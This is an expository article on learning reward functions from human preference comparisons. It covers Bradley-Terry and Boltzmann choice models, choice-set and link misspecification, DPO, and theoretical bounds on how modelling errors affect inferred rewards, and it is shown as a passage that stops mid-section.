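# Wrong choice sets and wrong comparison models in learning rewards from human preferences

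## How a reward is inferred from comparisons and which assumptions can fail

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what people want from the choices they make. The system learns a reward function, which gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. A later stage of training searches for behaviour that earns high numbers. Researchers adopted this method because most goals are hard to write as a formula, while almost anyone can look at two summaries of an article and pick the better one. Roboticists use it to teach machines how to move around people, and developers of language models use it to turn text predictors into assistants that answer questions.

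Choices don't include numerical rewards, so the learner (the algorithm that infers the rewards) has to make two assumptions about the annotator (the person or AI judge who chose). It assumes which options the annotator was choosing between, and how the rewards of those options determine the probability of choosing each. People overlook options, lose concentration and differ from one another, so both assumptions are usually wrong to some degree. Statisticians call this misspecification. Researchers disagree about how much it harms the learned reward and a language model trained on that reward.

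### From one choice to a difference in reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that the user should check a current source. These two answers are the choice set. If the annotator picks the second, the learner has one piece of evidence that it has the higher reward.

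It is only evidence, because annotators make mistakes. The usual way to allow for them is the Boltzmann-rational rule, under which the probability of choosing an option $c$ from a choice set $C$ is proportional to the exponential of its reward $r(c)$ times a constant $\beta$:

$$P(c \mid C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how closely choices follow rewards. At $\beta = 0$ the annotator picks at random, and when $\beta$ is large the annotator almost always picks the best option. If two answers differ in reward by 1, the annotator picks the better one about 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and about 95% of the time at $\beta = 3$. For any fixed $\beta$ above 0, mistakes become rarer as the difference in reward grows.

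The exponential rule is used partly for convenience, but it can also be derived in at least two ways, neither of which is evidence that people really choose this way. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives it as the maximum-entropy distribution, roughly the one that builds in the fewest extra assumptions, for a person whose choices come on average within a fixed distance of the best available. The second derivation adds a random disturbance to each option's reward and assumes the annotator takes the option with the highest total. If the disturbances follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the result is exactly this rule.

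With only two options, $A$ and $B$, the rule simplifies to

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[r(A) - r(B)]\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces it to work by Zermelo in 1929, which Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952. The model depends on the rewards only through their difference, the reward gap. Because $\beta$ only multiplies this gap, practitioners usually set it to 1 and let the rewards be larger or smaller.

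The link function, here the S-shaped logistic curve $\sigma$, turns a reward gap into a probability. Other curves can be used, such as the probit link, which is the cumulative normal distribution and is correct if the disturbances are normal. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) leaves the link unknown and requires only that it be a cumulative distribution function, which never falls as the gap grows.

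The same data imply different relative sizes for reward gaps depending on the link. Suppose annotators prefer $A$ to $B$ 75% of the time and $C$ to $D$ 99% of the time. Under both links, the preferred answer in each pair has the higher reward, but the reward gap between $C$ and $D$ is 4.2 times the gap between $A$ and $B$ under the logistic link and 3.4 times under the probit link. Below, "comparison model" means the whole assumed rule that leads from the rewards of the options to the probability of each choice, including the link.

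### Fitting the rewards, and what a wrong model converges to

Given many comparisons, the learner looks for the reward function under which the observed choices would have been most probable. This is maximum likelihood. For the Bradley-Terry model with $\beta = 1$, it means choosing $r$ to maximise

$$\sum_i \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_i^{w}) - r(x_i, y_i^{l})\big)$$

where $x_i$ is a prompt, $y_i^{w}$ the response that the annotator preferred and $y_i^{l}$ the one that lost. For a single pair the answer is easy to work out by hand. If 80 annotators out of 100 prefer $A$, the fitted gap is the logarithm of 80/20, about 1.39.

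Language models have far too many possible responses to fit a separate score for each one. Engineers instead take a pretrained language model and replace the final layer, which predicts words, with one that outputs a single number. They train this network, the reward model, on the comparisons. It can then score prompts and responses that no annotator has seen, which makes it useful but also makes its errors hard to spot.

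If annotators really do choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, and the network can represent their reward, then more comparisons bring the fitted gaps closer to the true ones (under the usual technical conditions). If the model is wrong, the estimates still settle down, but on something else. Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, gives a short argument. Call the true distribution of choices $g$ and the learner's version of it $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for everything the learner can adjust. As the data grow, the average log-likelihood approaches

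$$\mathbb{E}_g[\log f_\theta] = \mathbb{E}_g[\log g] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(g \,\|\, f_\theta)$$

The last term is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and equals zero only when the two are the same. The learner cannot affect the first term on the right. Maximizing the likelihood therefore minimizes the KL divergence, so the learner ends up with the member of its assumed family closest to the truth, provided there is a single closest one.

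In *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models*, Fortunati, Gini and colleagues (2017) trace the result from Huber in 1967 through Akaike, who interpreted it in terms of KL divergence in 1972, to White in 1982. They use the term "pseudo-true parameter" for the value the estimate converges to.

"Closest" here refers to predicted choices, and two reward functions can predict nearly the same choices while differing considerably in some of their gaps. Collecting more data doesn't fix this, because it only reduces the scatter of the estimates around the pseudo-true value. The usual formula for error bars also fails when the model is wrong. The Stanford notes derive a replacement, the sandwich estimator, but it measures that scatter and not the distance to the true reward, so the error bars can be narrow even when the estimate is wrong.

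Even the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model can be far from the annotators' actual preferences. Suppose that annotators prefer $A$ to $B$ 90% of the time, $B$ to $C$ 90% of the time, and $C$ to $A$ 90% of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors. Fang and colleagues point out that no set of scores can reproduce this pattern. If each pair comes up equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts an even split for every pair, even though the annotators have a strong, consistent preference within each one.

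### What comparisons cannot reveal

Comparisons cannot determine every feature of a reward, even when the comparison model is correct. Adding 100 to every reward leaves the differences between rewards unchanged, so no comparison can detect it. The ambiguity is slightly greater for language models, because annotators normally compare two responses to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) treats two reward functions as equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Comparisons within prompts cannot show whether a good answer to a medical question has a higher reward than a good answer to a request for a poem.

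A learner that assumes the logistic link with $\beta = 1$ also recovers the scale of the reward. If annotators split 73 to 27, for example, it infers a gap of 1, but that number depends on the assumed pattern of mistakes. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that noisy comparisons of the Boltzmann kind carry more information about the reward than comparisons without any errors. An annotator who never errs picks the better answer whatever the margin, and so reveals only the order. If annotators err more often on close pairs, their choices reveal the margins too. Skalse and colleagues add that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data.

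Without an assumption about the link function, comparisons cannot determine the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward and stretching the link function horizontally by a factor of two leaves every predicted choice probability unchanged.

The Boltzmann rule also implies something about choices from larger sets. Take the ratio of the probabilities of two options, $a$ and $b$. The sum in the denominator cancels, leaving $\exp(\beta[r(a) - r(b)])$, which does not involve any other option. So for any two choice sets $C$ and $C'$ that both contain $a$ and $b$,

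$$\frac{P(a \mid C)}{P(b \mid C)} = \frac{P(a \mid C')}{P(b \mid C')}$$

This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), and Luce stated it as the ratio condition in 1959. In the standard counterexample, a commuter is equally likely to drive or take the red bus. The city then adds a blue bus that differs only in its paint. IIA requires driving and the red bus to remain equally likely, and the two buses are equally attractive, so each of the three options must now have a probability of one third. A real commuter would more plausibly still drive half the time and split the other half between the buses. Pooling choices from annotators with different tastes can also violate IIA, even if each annotator satisfies it.

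IIA doesn't constrain choices from a single pair, since there is no third option to add. It matters when the learner uses rewards inferred from pairs to predict choices from longer lists, or when it learns from rankings. The standard model for rankings, Plackett-Luce, treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the annotator picks the top-ranked option from the full list, then the next from those left, and so on, following the Boltzmann rule at each step.

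### Choices from sets that nobody wrote down

So far the choice set has been known, because the annotator had two responses on a screen. Jeon and colleagues showed that the same formula fits many other kinds of behaviour once the learner supplies a choice set. They call this reward-rational implicit choice. It combines the set of options the person could have chosen with a grounding function, which translates each option into robot behaviour so that it can have a reward. Their examples come from robotics.

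| What the person does | Choice set the learner assumes |
|---|---|
| Compares two behaviours | The two behaviours on display |
| Demonstrates a task | Every way the person could have carried it out |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Every push the person could have given |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off, or leaving it alone |
| Gives an instruction | Every instruction the person could have given |

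Much of what a learner can infer from a person's choice depends on the options the person passed over. For example, a robot told "Do not go into the water" could comply by standing still. But a person who wanted that could have said so, so a learner that considers the other possible instructions will conclude that the robot should move.

One demonstration counts as a choice over thousands of alternatives that nobody had to list. In the environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were the most informative feedback early on, and comparisons became more informative later, once the learner had only details left to learn. However, the implicit set of alternatives is a guess, and Jeon and colleagues warned that a learner may infer a worse reward if it gets the set wrong.

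Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, named the error that occurs when the options a learner assumes a person considered differ from the options the person actually considered. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping is all they noticed. A robot that assumes they also saw the cheaper, fuller packet concludes that they like flashy wrapping and paying more. The comparison model can also be wrong, for example when it ignores that an annotator stops reading and guesses on one pair in ten. Even the worst answer then wins 5% of the time, so a Bradley-Terry learner never infers a reward gap above about 2.9, however bad that answer is.

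In the formula, the robot in the shop sums over the wrong options in the denominator, while the learner with the bored annotator has the right options but the wrong curve. The two errors can occur together, and data from pairs alone may not show which one is present. The choice set can be wrong even when the screen shows just two responses, because an annotator may skim one of them or judge both against an answer they had in mind.

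### From the learned reward to a language model

The standard way to fine-tune a language model on preferences starts with a pretrained model that engineers have also trained on good example answers. That model produces pairs of responses, annotators compare them, and the engineers fit a reward model to the comparisons. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score well under the reward model. Researchers call the language model a policy at this stage, meaning a rule that assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to each response $y$ to a prompt $x$.

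Pursuing the score alone would be risky, because the reward model is reliable only on responses like those the annotators saw. The objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, or reference policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

A larger $\tau$ keeps the policy closer to the reference. (Many papers write $\beta$ for this constant, which invites confusion with the annotator's $\beta$.) The problem has an exact solution:

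$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities of the responses to a prompt add up to 1. The best policy reweights each response's probability under the reference policy according to the exponential of the response's reward. In practice, engineers approximate this policy, usually with a reinforcement-learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

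Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes only $Z(x)$ in the formula, so the constant that comparisons cannot reveal does not affect the policy. An error in the gap between two rewards does affect it, and the exponential magnifies the error. If the learned gap between two responses is too large by 0.2 and $\tau$ is 0.1, the odds between them are too high by a factor of $e^2$, or about seven. The scale of the rewards also matters, because doubling them all has the same effect as halving $\tau$. Kallus avoids that dependence by fixing in advance how far the policy may move from the reference, so that multiplying all the rewards by a positive constant leaves the policy unchanged.

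A further difficulty is that optimisation moves the policy toward responses that the reward model overrates, including kinds that were rare or absent in the comparisons. Liu and colleagues conclude that a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons does not guarantee a good policy.

Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, reaches the same target in one step. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula for the optimal policy around so that it gives the reward in terms of the policy:

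$$r(x,y) = \tau \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \tau \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ would be very expensive to compute, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt and cancels from the reward gap. What remains goes into the Bradley-Terry model in place of the rewards, and the engineers train the language model directly by minimising, over all comparisons,

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\tau \log \frac{\pi(y^{w} \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{w} \mid x)} - \tau \log \frac{\pi(y^{l} \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{l} \mid x)}\right)$$

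Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. In tests on controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, it did at least as well as the PPO pipeline. But DPO still uses an implicit reward, based on the log ratio of the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to a response, and it still assumes a logistic link between rewards and preferences. If that link is wrong, the error distorts the policy directly, with no separate reward model that someone could inspect first.

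### Where comparisons stand in 2026

Some training rewards now come from programs instead of human comparisons. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer or run the tests and return a 1 or a 0. These verifiable rewards need no comparison model, and much of the training of DeepSeek-R1, a well-known reasoning model, used them. Liu and colleagues (April 2026) regard them as a complement to preference learning, not a replacement, because no checker can score helpfulness, tone or style.

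For tasks whose answers cannot be checked automatically, developers increasingly use a language model as the judge. This is much cheaper than paying people, and the survey cites results in which it matches human feedback on summarisation and dialogue. Many systems keep some human labels as a reference. Current research tries to make the judging more explicit. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) scores responses to such tasks against written criteria called rubrics, and *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (November 2026) addresses reward models that write out their evaluations and how to supervise that process. Some of this work still relies on comparisons. For example, *C2* (2026) adds rubrics to reward models but trains them from binary preferences.

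A survey of published methods cannot show how the leading laboratories divide their own training among these signals. But an AI judge that picks the better of two responses is an annotator like any other. To fit a reward to its choices, a learner has to assume what the judge compared and how its choices depend on the reward. The judge's mistakes, like a person's, may not follow a logistic curve.

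## The case that reward errors shrink as the human model improves

No learner will ever have a perfect model of how people choose. Psychologists and economists have worked on one for decades and still disagree. If any small flaw in the model could ruin the inferred reward, reward learning would be a doubtful way to tell machines what people want. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a small flaw can do this. But it also makes a mathematical case that the reward becomes more accurate as the model does, which would make flaws tolerable and work on better models worthwhile.

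Their paper concerns demonstrations. The argument also applies to comparisons, but there its protection against reward errors depends heavily on which responses the annotators compared and how strongly they preferred one to the other.

### A bound on the reward error

Let $\theta$ stand for the numbers that define the reward, such as the weights a driver puts on speed and on safety. Write $g_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability that a person with reward $\theta$ takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and $f_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability that the learner assumes. Hong and colleagues measure the distance between the two in two ways, both based on the KL divergence:

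$$D_{\text{worst}} = \sup_{\theta,\, s} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(g_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,f_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\big), \qquad D_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(g_{\theta^*}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,f_{\theta^*}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big]$$

The worst-case error of a human model is its largest error over all situations and all rewards a person might have. The average error uses only the person's true reward, $\theta^*$, and averages over the situations the person actually meets. A driver model that is accurate on dry roads and very inaccurate on ice has a large worst-case error, but its average error is small if the driver lives somewhere warm.

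The stability theorem needs only the average error to be small. If $\hat\theta$ is the reward that the learner infers, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\, D_{\text{avg}}$$

The left side is the squared distance between the inferred and true reward parameters, averaged over the demonstrations the person might have given. The constant $c$ comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity, which requires the logarithm of $f_\theta(a \mid s)$, as a function of $\theta$, to curve downward everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature $c$. The likelihood then has a single peak and drops quickly on either side, so a small modelling error can't move the peak very far.

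Halving the model error halves the bound on the squared distance, but halving the bound on the distance itself requires cutting the model error to a quarter. The inequality has no term for dataset size, although a small dataset produces errors even when the model is perfect, so it is safest to read the inequality as a statement about large datasets.

The likelihood is log-concave when the person makes a single choice by the Boltzmann rule and the reward is linear in $\theta$, though the curvature may be weak in some directions. Log-concavity can fail when actions have long-term consequences, and Hong and colleagues themselves give a counterexample. In that case, the value of an action depends on the best plans that could follow it. A change in $\theta$ can change which plan is best, and the log-likelihood can curve upward at that point.

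Two corollaries apply the theorem to common human biases. In the first, the person has false beliefs about what actions do, as a new pilot might overestimate an engine's thrust, but the learner assumes those beliefs are correct. In the second, the person is more short-sighted than the learner thinks. The usual measure of short-sightedness is the discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. In both cases, the bound on the squared reward error is proportional to the size of the bias. For false beliefs, that size is the error in the believed transition probabilities. For short-sightedness, it is the difference between the person's discount factor and the one the learner assumes.

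The same small bias matters much more when people plan far ahead. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 at every step, forever. The total discounted reward is 10 with a discount factor of 0.90 and about 9.1 with 0.89. With factors of 0.99 and 0.98, which also differ by 0.01, the totals are 100 and 50. A bound that grows in proportion to the bias can therefore be too large to be useful in long tasks.

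### What happened in the experiments

Hong and colleagues tested the relationship in a gridworld, where an agent moves around a small board one square at a time, and in Lunar Lander, a simulation in which the player fires engines to land a spacecraft. The first tests used simulated demonstrators with known biases, so the experimenters knew the true reward and could measure exactly how wrong the learner's model was. The inferred reward became more accurate as the assumed model came closer to the demonstrator. A further test with 10 human demonstrators also supported the theory. Nobody knows the true rule people use to choose, so any figure for the model error with people is an estimate.

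Each experiment inferred a single number, whereas a reward model for language must learn the relative importance of thousands of features at once. The experiments are easier tests because, with one parameter, the likelihood can't be sharply curved in one direction and nearly flat in another.

An earlier study, *Human irrationality* (2021), also found that having the right human model improves reward learning. It compared a learner that knew how a simulated person was irrational with one that always assumed the Boltzmann rule, in randomly generated decision problems and in a driving task. Assuming the wrong model harmed reward learning far more than the irrationality itself did. In one gridworld, a person who looks no more than four steps ahead notices the reward at the bottom of the board but misses the one at the top. A learner that assumes farsighted planning sees the person go down and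 infers that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one.

That result is consistent with the stability theorem, since modeling someone who looks four steps ahead as a farsighted planner is a large error. But it also means that the theorem gives little assurance when a learner uses the Boltzmann rule merely because it is convenient.

### How a tiny error can ruin the inference

This guarantee does not hold without log-concavity. Hong and colleagues prove that, however small the worst-case error $D_{\text{worst}}$ is, the inferred reward can be arbitrarily far from the truth. They illustrate this with a bandit problem, which is a decision with no later consequences.

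The following version shows how this can happen, using numbers that are not from the paper. A person picks numbers, trying to hit a target that the learner doesn't know. The picks follow a normal curve around the target with a standard deviation of 1. The true target is 2, and the learner has ten recorded picks, all fairly close to 2. The learner's model of the person is exactly right for every target except 1,000. For a person aiming at 1,000, the model takes 1% of the probability from the normal curve and spreads it evenly over ten intervals, each 0.002 wide and centred on one of the recorded picks.

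The KL divergence between the person and the model is then never more than about 0.01. But each interval has a probability of 0.001 and a width of 0.002, so its density is 0.5, while a normal curve with this standard deviation never rises above 0.4. All ten picks are therefore more likely under a target of 1,000 than under any other, so maximum likelihood chooses 1,000.

Hong and colleagues call such biases adversarial and think they are unlikely in practice. In this version, the model's errors have to be exactly where the data fell, and there is no reason to expect human failings like short-sightedness to match the data that way. An eleventh pick would almost certainly fall outside all the intervals and immediately rule out 1,000. The likelihood also falls as the target moves away from 2 and then jumps up again at 1,000, so it isn't log-concave.

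This construction requires continuous actions. The likelihood of a continuous action is a density, which can be very large over an interval that has almost no probability. With only two options, the likelihood of a choice is an ordinary probability. By Pinsker's inequality, if the KL divergence between two distributions is $D$, the probability of any event differs between them by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. A KL divergence of 0.01 can therefore change the probability of preferring one response by at most about 7 percentage points, so a choice that is nearly impossible under some reward can't become common.

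### The same bound for comparisons

This doesn't yet guarantee a small reward error, because a small change in probability can correspond to a large change in the reward gap. The following derivation, which is not in the paper by Hong and colleagues, extends their bound to comparisons and gives the condition under which the reward error stays small.

Let $g$ now be the true probability of each choice within a pair, and $f_\theta$ the probability under the learner's Bradley-Terry model. As before, the average loss $L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[-\log f_\theta]$ is the unavoidable randomness of the choices plus a KL divergence. At the true reward, that divergence is the model error $D = \mathbb{E}[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(g \,\|\, f_{\theta^*})]$. At $\hat\theta$, the learner's own answer with unlimited data, it can't be below zero. So the true reward looks worse to the learner than its own answer by at most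 the model error:

$$L(\theta^*) - L(\hat\theta) \le D$$

If the loss curves upward with a curvature of at least $c$ between the two points, then moving away from its minimum has a cost:

$$L(\theta^*) - L(\hat\theta) \ge \frac{c}{2}\,\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|^2$$

Together, the two inequalities give $\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le 2D/c$, which has the same form as the theorem for demonstrations. The argument doesn't depend on what is wrong with the comparison model. Annotators may be careless or biased, or follow a different link function, and $D$ measures the total effect.

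Everything now depends on $c$. Suppose that the reward is linear, so that each response has a list of features $\phi$ and its reward is the weighted sum $\theta^\top \phi$. For a pair of responses, let $z$ be the difference between their features and $p = \sigma(\theta^\top z)$ the predicted probability that the first one wins. Differentiating the loss twice gives

$$\nabla^2 L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,p(1-p)\, z z^\top\,\big]$$

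and $c$ is the smallest eigenvalue of this matrix between $\hat\theta$ and $\theta^*$, meaning the curvature in the flattest direction. Statisticians know the same matrix, added up over the comparisons, as the Fisher information. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use it to decide which pairs are worth paying annotators to label.

There are two ways for $c$ to be small. One is that the preferences are nearly certain. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the annotator is equally likely to pick either response, but falls to 0.09 at 90% and to about 0.01 at 99%. Shen and colleagues compare a pair with a nearly certain preference to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, whose result reveals little about the ability of either. If the true preference is 99% and the model predicts 99.9%, the KL divergence is only 0.014, but under the logistic link the inferred reward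 gap is 6.9 instead of 4.6. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that reward inference from behaviour is highly sensitive to even mild errors. The next section covers their argument.

The other way is that the pairs don't vary in some feature. If the two responses in every pair have the same length, the length component of $z$ is always zero. The loss is then flat in that direction, so $c$ is zero, and the comparisons contain no information about how much length matters. Two features that always change together cause the same problem, because the learner can't tell which of them the annotators care about.

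Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, deal with this by counting an error in each direction only as much as the compared pairs vary in it. They assume that the comparison model is correct, so their result concerns sampling error alone, which they show to shrink with the square root of the number of comparisons. The same curvature still appears in it. Their bound is divided by

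$$\gamma = \frac{1}{2 + e^{LB} + e^{-LB}}$$

where $L$ and $B$ are limits on the size of the feature vectors and of the weights. This is $p(1-p)$ for a reward gap of $LB$. For a gap of 5, it is 0.0066, about 38 times smaller than for an even split.

A learned reward that is accurate on the compared pairs can still lead to a bad choice elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible actions in which choosing the action with the highest estimated reward earns, on average, at least 0.1 less than the best action, however many comparisons the learner has. A version of the method that lowers the estimates for actions the comparisons cover poorly avoids this failure.

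For a neural reward model, the loss is not convex in all the weights, so no single $c$ holds for the whole network. The calculation applies to the final layer when the other layers are frozen, because the reward is then linear in the features they compute. If training caused those earlier layers to discard information about something people care about, the bound does not correct for this.

### Flipping one label in ten

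A small example, also worked out independently of the papers, shows how tight the bound is. Suppose that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, but 10% of their labels are recorded the wrong way round and the learner assumes that none are. If the true probability of preferring $A$ is $p$, the recorded probability is

$$q = \varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,p, \qquad \varepsilon = 0.1$$

When the true reward gap between two responses is 1, annotators prefer the better one 73.1% of the time, but the flips reduce this to 68.5% in the data. The learner therefore infers a gap of $\log(0.685/0.315)$, or 0.78. When the true gap is 4, the flips reduce the rate from 98.2% to 88.6%, and the learner infers a gap of 2.05.

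We can apply the bound by treating each gap as a single parameter and letting $c$ be the smallest value of $p(1-p)$ between the learned gap and the true one.

| | True gap 1 | True gap 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned gap | 0.78 | 2.05 |
| Model error $D$ | 0.0053 | 0.120 |
| Curvature $c$ | 0.197 | 0.0177 |
| Actual squared error | 0.05 | 3.8 |
| Bound $2D/c$ | 0.053 | 13.6 |

The bound is almost exact for the small gap and more than three times too high for the large one, though it correctly indicates that the large gap's error is serious. Flipping 10% of the labels produces a squared error 76 times larger for the large gap than for the small one, partly because the flips change a strong preference by more and partly because the curvature there is much weaker. The learner also infers that the large gap is 2.6 times the small one, when it is actually four times. It still ranks every response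 correctly, which may be enough for some uses (a later section discusses whether fine-tuning needs more than the order).

The errors shrink as the mismatch shrinks. If only 5% of labels are flipped, the squared errors fall to 0.013 for the smaller gap and 1.8 for the larger one. At 1%, they are 0.0005 and 0.19. The estimate of the larger gap improves more slowly, and even at 1% the learner infers 3.56 instead of 4.

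### More data or a better model

The learner in this example gets gaps of 0.78 and 2.05 even with unlimited data, so more comparisons would not help. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, separate the two sources of error in a related problem. Their learner can't see everything that affects the reward, such as a user's real goal, and has to estimate it with a model learned from earlier interactions. Their bound on the reward error is the sum of a sampling term, a model-mismatch term, and a term for the regularisation that keeps the calculation stable. Extra comparisons reduce only the sampling term. The other two shrink roughly with the square root of the learned model's error, which agrees with Hong and colleagues' bound on the squared distance. Zolnouri and Cayci assume that the annotator follows the Bradley-Terry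 model exactly, so they prove stability against wrong features but not against a wrong link.

A policy can also degrade gradually as feedback errors grow, provided that its learner allows for them. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, study a learner that collects labels from $M$ sources, such as annotators and AI judges, over $K$ rounds. Each source's preference probabilities may deviate from the ideal ones by a total of at most $\omega$. Compared with the best policy, their algorithm loses reward on the order of $\sqrt{K/M} + \omega$, and they prove that no algorithm can do much better. A learner that treats the same labels as perfect can lose as much as $\omega\sqrt{K}$. With 10,000 rounds, four sources and a total deviation of 50, their algorithm loses about 100 and the other learner up to 5,000, ignoring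 constants and logarithms.

Sometimes a better human model needs only one more parameter. If the learner in the example knew that 10% of labels were flipped, it could invert the formula and recover both gaps exactly. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) uses the same formula and estimates the flip rate from data. It first trains the reward on some of the comparisons, then freezes it and estimates the flip rate on held-out comparisons. The method can identify only rates below one half, because above that a reversed reward with fewer flips would fit equally well.

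Other flaws are harder to correct. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models an annotator whose inattention shrinks the effect of the reward gap and who otherwise leans toward some default. At half attention, the maximum information a label can provide about the gap falls to a quarter of its full-attention value. Worse, the choices on a pair depend only on the default plus the product of attention and the gap. A weak preference from an attentive annotator can therefore produce the same choices as a strong preference from a distracted one, and the learner needs information besides the labels to tell them apart.

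Changing how people choose can also reduce the mismatch between their choices and the assumed preference model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) starts from the finding that learned rewards are better aligned when that model is closer to how people form preferences. It tests three ways of moving people toward the model. The first shows them the quantities that determine preferences under the model, but this requires knowing the true reward, so it is only a proof of concept. The second trains them to follow the model, and the third changes the wording of the question. Rewording takes the least effort, but its effects were significant only for particular models in particular settings.

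## The case that small modelling errors can cause large reward errors

Hong and colleagues measure the error in a learned reward by the distance between its parameters and the true ones. Skalse and Abate argue that this is the wrong measure. They use one they consider better, and prove that a learner with an almost exactly correct model of human behaviour can still infer a reward that ranks the possible courses of action in reverse order.

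Their theorems concern inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a reward from how someone acts, usually over many steps. Only some of the theorems apply to comparisons. When a system learns from comparisons, though, a small error in one strong preference can greatly change what it predicts about another pair.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Suppose three answers to a prompt have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and a learner infers 0, 10 and 20. The Euclidean distance between the two lists is about 20, yet the learner ranks every answer correctly. Now suppose the true rewards are 0, 0.01 and 0.02, and the learner infers 0.02, 0.01 and 0. The distance is only about 0.03, but the learner ranks the answers in reverse order.

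Skalse and Abate instead use the STARC metric, which Skalse developed with other colleagues. It first removes from each reward everything that can't affect which policy is better. For a single prompt, this means subtracting the average reward of the answers. The metric then divides each reward by its length as a vector, so that scale doesn't matter, and takes half the distance between the results. A value of 0 means the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means they rank them in the opposite order. The two examples above score 0 and 1. Swapping the rewards of the best two answers in the first example would give 0.5.

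When actions have later consequences, the metric must remove the effects of two more kinds of change to the reward. Potential shaping adds some reward earlier and subtracts it later, adjusted for the discount factor, so that every policy's total changes by the same amount. Redistribution moves reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward.

The main argument for STARC is that it limits regret, the reward lost by trusting the learned reward. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of a policy $\pi$ under the true reward $R$. If the learned reward $\hat R$ rates $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$, then

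$$J(\pi_1) - J(\pi_2) \;\le\; U \cdot \Big(\max_\pi J(\pi) - \min_\pi J(\pi)\Big)\cdot d(R, \hat R)$$

where $d$ is the STARC distance and $U$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the two rewards. There is a matching lower bound, so a large distance means that some switch of policy really would be costly. Any other metric with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

STARC isn't the right metric for every purpose. Its bounds cover the worst pair of policies, including policies nobody would consider, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a weaker guarantee might allow a more lenient metric. STARC also ignores the scale of the reward, even though scale affects a language model trained with a KL penalty.

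### Which errors a learner can tolerate

A behavioural model is a rule that turns a reward into behaviour. Three are standard in this field. Under the optimal model, a person always takes a best action. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, a person applies the Boltzmann rule to the long-run value of each action. Under the maximal causal entropy model, a person maximises total reward plus a bonus for acting randomly, which makes plans that need perfect execution less attractive.

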